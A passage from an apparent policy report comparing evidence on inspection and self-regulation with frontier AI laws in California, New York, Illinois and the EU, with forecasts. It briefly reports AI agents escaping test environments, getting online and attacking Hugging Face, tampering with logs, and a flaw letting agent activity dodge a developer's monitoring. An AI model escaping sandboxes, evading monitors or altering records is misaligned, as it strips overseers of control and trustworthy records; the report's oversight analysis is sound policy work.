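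Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance history, or if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they saw the commitment as a way to get out of trouble. Self-regulation therefore did least for the companies that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their study is also observational, and regulators may have watched some facilities for reasons related to their behavior.

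Their result qualifies the case for threats in *Responsive Regulation*. Regular scrutiny seems to help a company keep a promise it made willingly, but a company threatened into making a promise may not mean to keep it.

### Inspectors who stay

An inspector who visits once a year sees a company behaving better than usual. Accreditors visit American hospitals, for example, without warning every few years. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena reported in 2017 that 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during a week with a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care while inspectors are present.

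Nuclear regulators narrow the gap by keeping inspectors at the plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted resident inspectors in 1977 and assigned the first 20 the next year. It expanded the program quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and had inspectors at every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The inspectors work for the government and have a legal right of access, so a plant's owner cannot send them away.

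There is little systematic evidence on how much resident inspectors catch. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. This is believable, but one inspector's anecdote does not show how often it happens or whether visiting inspectors would have found the same problems. A proper comparison would be difficult because every American plant has had resident inspectors for 45 years.

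The best-known failure was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers making repairs discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the plant's resident inspectors had not recognized what the signs meant. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections there had produced inaccurate and incomplete information.

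Permanent inspectors may also come to see things the company's way, which scholars call capture. To reduce this risk, the NRC discourages resident inspectors, who usually live near the plant, from socializing with plant employees (NRC, 2022), and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships.

The agency also rotates its inspectors. From 1997 it capped each assignment at seven years, and in September 2025 it approved an increase to ten (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). NRC staff argued that other safeguards would detect a loss of objectivity. The inspector general did not substantiate a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings. One unsubstantiated complaint is weak evidence of how common capture is, particularly since its subtler forms would not lead to a complaint.

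Longer tours have a practical advantage because an inspector who moves on too soon takes away years of knowledge about one plant. When the NRC (1997) considered how to balance objectivity against experience, inspector turnover was rising each year and the agency could not train enough replacements.

Rotation also does nothing about pressure at headquarters. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and wanted to shut it down early, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general later found that wanting to spare the owner the cost had influenced the decision.

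Bank supervision is a more direct example of capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at the largest banks, and after the financial crisis it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had performed. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. These interviews come from one institution, but they suggest that a cap of seven or ten years does not address capture that happens early.

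The presence of inspectors is also a poor measure of how much they inspect. On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner program that, with related changes, will cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cites the industry's improved performance and instructions from Congress and the president. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the program is still based on having at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. A law that only required inspectors on site would therefore permit a large cut in inspection hours.

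### How well does this carry over to frontier AI?

The studies with the strongest designs depend most on conditions that frontier AI lacks. OSHA's lottery covered thousands of workplaces where people get hurt every year. Frontier AI has perhaps ten large developers, so a regulator could visit all of them and a lottery would serve little purpose.

Frontier laws also target harms that are too rare for anyone to measure a rule's effect on them directly. If each of ten developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the industry would have one about every ten years. A rule that halved the risk would lengthen the interval to about 20 years, and it would take many decades to tell the difference from luck. OSHA could use past injuries to decide where to send its inspectors, but catastrophes are too rare to guide an AI regulator in the same way.

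Random checks can still work inside a company. A large developer may have few models, but it runs a huge number of tests and agent sessions, which can stand in for the many similar sites required for an inspection lottery. Aviation reporting similarly gets around the rarity of crashes by collecting near misses. If a developer promised to monitor every session but missed 5% of them, an inspector who checked 60 sessions at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The same sample would almost certainly miss a single dangerous session among 10,000. Random checks are therefore suited to finding widespread neglect, but finding rare dangerous events requires monitoring software and inspectors who know where to look.

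The evidence on planning applies only partly to frontier AI. Frontier AI fits Coglianese and Lazer's conditions very closely, because developers differ and nobody can measure catastrophic risk. But Bennear could estimate an effect only because facilities reported their releases every year. Without a similar measure, a regulator could mistake a detailed plan for evidence that a company is safe. The six-year limit is also a concern, though AI models change so quickly that developers may find new improvements each time they plan for a new generation. That pace could also make a plan written for the previous generation useless within months.

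Naming a responsible person probably carries over better, because it does not require many companies. At OpenAI, one person who received every report of agents getting online and had the power to stop the tests might have connected the May sighting with the July outage before the attack on Hugging Face. But in the diversity study, the people in charge could measure their progress by counting managers each year. An AI safety officer would need an equally concrete measure, such as the share of agent sessions monitored or the time it takes to investigate an alert.

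Close scrutiny of every developer is also easier when there are few of them. Short and Toffel's finding about competitors may matter more in AI, where developers cite one another's behavior as a reason to relax their own promises. Their finding about poor compliers is less encouraging, because it means that new commitments deserve the least trust when they come from developers that have published the least or broken promises before.

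Of the features here, on-site inspection has the weakest evidence but probably fits frontier AI best. Models used inside a company change too fast for yearly visits, and much of the risk depends on systems that outsiders cannot reach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR's tester found while working inside Anthropic. Changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitoring system was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is one example, but it identifies a particular problem and explains why an outsider would have missed it, which the NRC employee's remark does not.

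Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to take serious concerns to the company's board if managers do not resolve them. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. But until a law gives evaluators a right to be there, comparing them to resident inspectors at nuclear plants overstates how secure their position is, because a developer can end the arrangement and a plant cannot.

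Two inspectors for each of ten developers would be only 20 people, as many as the NRC started with in 1978. Finding qualified inspectors and keeping them up to date is harder. Reactor designs change slowly, so an NRC inspector can build knowledge over a career. In AI, even a seven-year tour would be longer than ChatGPT has existed, and an inspector who stopped doing technical work would soon fall behind.

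Capture may be a greater danger in AI than in nuclear power, since an inspector's obvious next employer is the company they inspect. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators join one of the developer's competitors, which protects the developer's secrets but does not stop an evaluator from going easy on a developer in the hope of a job there. American banking law addresses that risk by barring certain senior examiners for a year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised, and an AI law could copy the rule. Such a ban would deter some recruits in a field that has few to spare, whereas random rechecks like Gujarat's would not.

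| Feature | Strength of the evidence | Conditions for transfer to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Strong: a large randomized trial and a matched comparison, both showing modest benefits | Inspectors draw tests and agent sessions at random within each developer; works for common failures, not rare ones |
| Inspectors' discretion | Fairly strong: a randomized trial of extra visits, plus a simulation of targeted ones | Inspectors have good information about where the danger lies, and some checks stay random |
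| Required planning | Moderate: quasi-experiments that rely on self-reported releases; the effect faded after about six years | Someone can judge the plan's quality and measure something besides paperwork; plans change with the models |
| A responsible person or committee | Moderate: a long observational study of 708 employers | The person has the authority to stop work, concrete measures of success and a regulator to answer to |
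| Self-regulation under scrutiny | Moderate: an observational study of industrial facilities | Regulators watch all developers closely and rely on enforcement for those with poor records |
| Inspectors on site | Weak: case histories, with failures as well as successes | The law guarantees access; inspectors keep their technical skills, face limits on later employment and have their work rechecked |

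## What does this research predict for the rules now in force?

By the end of 2027, SB 53's duties will have applied for two years and New York's for one, and the European Commission will have had its enforcement powers for 17 months. That is long enough to test some predictions. Matland's grid, which sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much people disagree about them, is a useful starting point. The placements and probabilities below are rough judgments informed by the research but not taken from any study.

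| Duty | Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's type | Who will mostly interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow your own framework | High | Low until a release is at stake | Experimental, then symbolic | Company lawyers |
| Evaluate models for severe risk | High | Low until a result threatens a release | Experimental, then symbolic | Safety staff |
| Report critical safety incidents | High | High | Symbolic | Company lawyers and the state offices that receive reports |
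| Summarize internal-use risk | Low about filing, high about content | Low | Mostly experimental | Company risk staff |
| Admit outside assessors | Fairly low where a law requires it | High | Political | Developers and the auditors they hire |

### Frameworks and tests

Company lawyers will probably treat the framework that SB 53 makes binding as a general description of how the company works, and keep specific safeguards in voluntary documents. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this, since neither company's legal framework ties a specific safeguard to a specific risk tier. There is about a 65% chance that neither framework will do so at the end of 2027.

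Little change seems likely, mainly because California can fine a developer for breaking a promise but not for leaving one out of its framework. Confidence is only moderate because the AI Office could push for firmer commitments in the public document that OpenAI uses in both Europe and California, and California's legislators could set minimum standards. A court penalty for breaking a framework looks very unlikely by then, perhaps 5%, because no official is known to have brought such a case.

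Safety staff will keep using judgment to settle inconclusive evaluations, and some companies will redefine their capability thresholds as models approach them. There is about an 80% chance that in 2027 Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI will reword a threshold and, within six months, decide that a new model does not reach it. Anthropic did both between August and September 2026. Thresholds that stayed the same all year would count against this forecast, as would a company changing its definitions only after a model had crossed the old ones.

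Rewording a threshold would confirm that the duty to evaluate leaves the most important decision to the people waiting to release the product. It would not be evidence of bad faith, because the new threshold may be better than the old one.

### Incidents and internal-use summaries

Cal OES's first yearly report will probably count fewer than ten critical safety incidents (85%), although in November the Governor of California referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms. This is because three of the four legal categories require actual harm, and in August Cal OES decided that even the attack on Hugging Face did not fit the fourth. Developers will probably keep disclosing some incidents voluntarily while saying the law did not require it.

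A count of ten or more would suggest that companies have been reporting more readily in private than their public statements imply. The forecast could also be impossible to score, because SB 53 requires "anonymized and aggregated information" but does not explicitly require a number.

New York and Illinois will apply the same definition from January, but different officials will interpret it. If New York's office decided that tampering with logs counts as deceiving the developer, companies would have trouble defending a narrower reading in California.

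The summaries of internal-use risk will probably become routine. Risk staff will file them on time, because filing takes little work and nobody outside the state government can read them. Staff will often reuse an assessment they have already done. If a summary from 2027 becomes public, there is about a 65% chance it will be based on tests of an earlier version of the model than the one employees were using when the company filed it. A summary based on new tests of the version in use would count against this prediction.

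The forecast can be scored only after a leak, a hearing or a lawsuit, such as California's case against OpenAI.

### Outside assessors

There is an 80% chance that no American state will have a law in force before 2028 that requires large developers to admit an outside assessor. Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. California could move sooner, since Governor-elect Becerra has told companies that they "do not get to grade their own safety" (Newsroom America). But a new California law usually takes effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). To act faster, legislators would need a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, or the state would have to use the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

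California would also need assessors, but the state does not have to publish its criteria for independent verifiers until May 2027. Moses gives 2029 as the date for the compulsory register of AI auditors, although Newsom's September order appears to bring some of that work forward to December 2027. An urgent law that put verifiers inside companies by the end of 2027 would prove the forecast wrong. A settlement or court order in the lawsuit against OpenAI could similarly require an outside monitor at that one company.

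In Illinois, developers and auditors will spend 2027 negotiating what the audit involves, and they will probably settle on a review of records. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that auditors must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but that developers may require them to read everything on site and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Levi and colleagues add that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have such standards, but nobody has yet written an equivalent for frontier AI safety, so audit firms will probably adapt the methods they already use.

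An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting or cybersecurity firm could meet that condition by hiring a few specialists. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit before the duty begins, and the terms of any such audit would be an early sign of what companies expect. If the auditor ran the model and chose which employees to interview, that would be evidence against the prediction that audits will mostly cover paperwork. The compulsory reports must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so from 2028 readers should be able to check what audits cover, unless the developer redacts those details.

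### What California still has to decide

Ziosi and the Carnegie Endowment group identify three choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how to sort information about incidents. They describe these choices as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting could expose the public to serious harm.

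The first recommendations on coverage from California's Department of Technology are due by 1 January 2027. According to AGORA, the department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to it. That is difficult without a register of large developers, but California could consult New York's if New York shares it.

No California agency can decide how detailed a framework must be. The legislature could do so by amending the act, or judges could do so slowly by deciding cases. A detailed framework gives a company more promises to break, so a requirement for detail would work best alongside a minimum standard that every company must meet. The legislature could reduce the risk of locking in bad rules by specifying procedures, such as which version of a model to test and who decides on its release. Procedures will probably go out of date more slowly than a particular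 test or score.

How incidents are sorted has hardly mattered so far, because the definition excludes most of them. It would matter a great deal if legislators widened the definition and Cal OES received dozens of reports a year. It would be better to rank those reports by what the model did than by the harm it caused, because actions such as evading monitoring, reaching an outside network or altering records could precede something worse. A ranking by harm would put the attack on Hugging Face near the bottom.

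New York could also send confidential reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. The idea is more practical because New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator. A shared record would help officials notice when several developers had the same kind of failure.

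Ziosi calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify". But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group's description better fits what happened in 2026, when a watchdog found the discrepancies in OpenAI's frameworks and Hugging Face was the first to announce the July attack.

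### How the four laws compare

Evidence from other fields gives some support to six features, and none of the four laws has all of them.

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer selects the auditor | No audit required | No audit required | No | Only when the Commission evaluates a model |
| Access to conduct as well as documents | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Unclear; depends on what counts as "materials" | The Commission can evaluate models |
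| Power to settle details | Almost none | Broad power to make rules | The agency issues guidance | Guidance and the Code of Practice |
| Agency staff | No fee on developers to pay for them | First full-time hire in September 2026; developers pay fees | Developers pay fees | A small specialist unit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover |
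| Protected reporting | Employees, but not contractors | Employees and contractors, under a general law | Employees, under the act and the state's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors, under an EU directive |

If the findings from other fields carry over, the gap between what the rules require and what developers do should narrow first in the European Union, at least for models already on the market. The main reason is that the Commission can examine a model and impose a fine big enough to matter to a large company. The most likely obstacle there is a shortage of qualified staff. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

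New York can do the most to improve its law without going back to the legislature. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended text is still vague, but the Department of Financial Services can now supply the details.

There is about a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 the department will have proposed a rule or issued guidance that defines at least one vague term in the act, such as "in detail". The office has the authority, a source of money and only a few companies to oversee. But it is starting with very few staff, and American agencies often took years to write the rules that the Dodd-Frank Act required. The forecast would be wrong if the department had published only forms and deadlines by then.

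A definition from New York could have effects well beyond the state. Developers will probably prefer one framework for all three states, so they may write it to satisfy the strictest office. Other legislatures are also borrowing the same text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower rules on California's model. States that borrow the wording also inherit its unsettled terms, and their officials may look to whichever office interpreted those terms first.

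### What the public will be able to check

Several new sources of information will appear in 2027:

- **California.** Besides the report on incidents from Cal OES, the Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on what covered employees disclose.
- **New York.** The new office will assess large developers and issue a report every year, according to Government Technology.
- **Illinois.** Large developers must publish their summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in a machine-readable format, a requirement that Wilson Sonsini found in neither of the other two states. The state agency will also prepare yearly reports, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the bill.

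Companies will also keep publishing system cards, frameworks and explanations of material changes. Anyone who saves copies can use them to score the forecasts about safeguards and thresholds.

Incident figures will be harder to interpret. A rise could mean that more has gone wrong or that companies have become more honest. Researchers could compare the official count with their own list of publicly known incidents, which would at least show how much the legal definition excludes. If the report on employees showed that they had disclosed many more problems than their companies reported, that would suggest underreporting, although some of the employees' concerns might be unfounded.

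Nobody outside the companies will know how many events they decided not to report. The public also won't see how many tests a company ran, or how many agent sessions it monitored, unless the company discloses those numbers. These figures would be better evidence than any summary of whether conduct has changed.

### What could upset the forecasts

At least one of the five main forecasts will probably fail. These five exclude the forecast that depends on a leaked summary and the small chance of a court penalty. If they were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be about 21%, but they are not, because a single event could overturn several at once.

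A severe incident is the most likely such event. The attack on Hugging Face changed what officials proposed, but almost five months later SB 53 still places the same duties on developers. If an incident killed people, however, legislators could find a two-thirds majority for an urgent law, and companies might adopt specific safeguards before anyone required them. Broad majorities are possible, since Illinois passed its act by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate even before the July attack. After such an incident, the forecasts about frameworks and outside assessors would fail first.

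Congress could also override the state laws, though the chance of that by the end of 2027 seems low, perhaps 10%. In July the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York law, and thought Illinois was more exposed because its law requires audits. An override would make some of the forecasts impossible to test, because companies would no longer have the duties whose interpretation is being forecast.

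The federal government could also weaken state duties through its contracts and through federal standards. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so an agency that bought access to a model could displace part of the law through its contract terms. All three states also let companies follow an approved federal standard in place of some state duties. Wilson Sonsini explains that California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, whereas in Illinois the federal standard would also have to match the state's risk-assessment and audit requirements.

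The third possibility is that AI makes checking take much less work. A watchdog, or a regulator with few staff, could have a model compare every framework, system card and public statement within minutes of a release. Companies would then find it harder to reinterpret a promise unnoticed, and some might respond by writing clearer promises. But companies could also use the same tools to produce longer and more convincing paperwork with almost no effort.

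Easier analysis would most help people who already have the evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, used a model to read the transcripts and could have covered far less without it. An Illinois auditor with the same tools could examine every agent session instead of a sample, but only if the developer agreed, or the state insisted, that "materials" include the logs.
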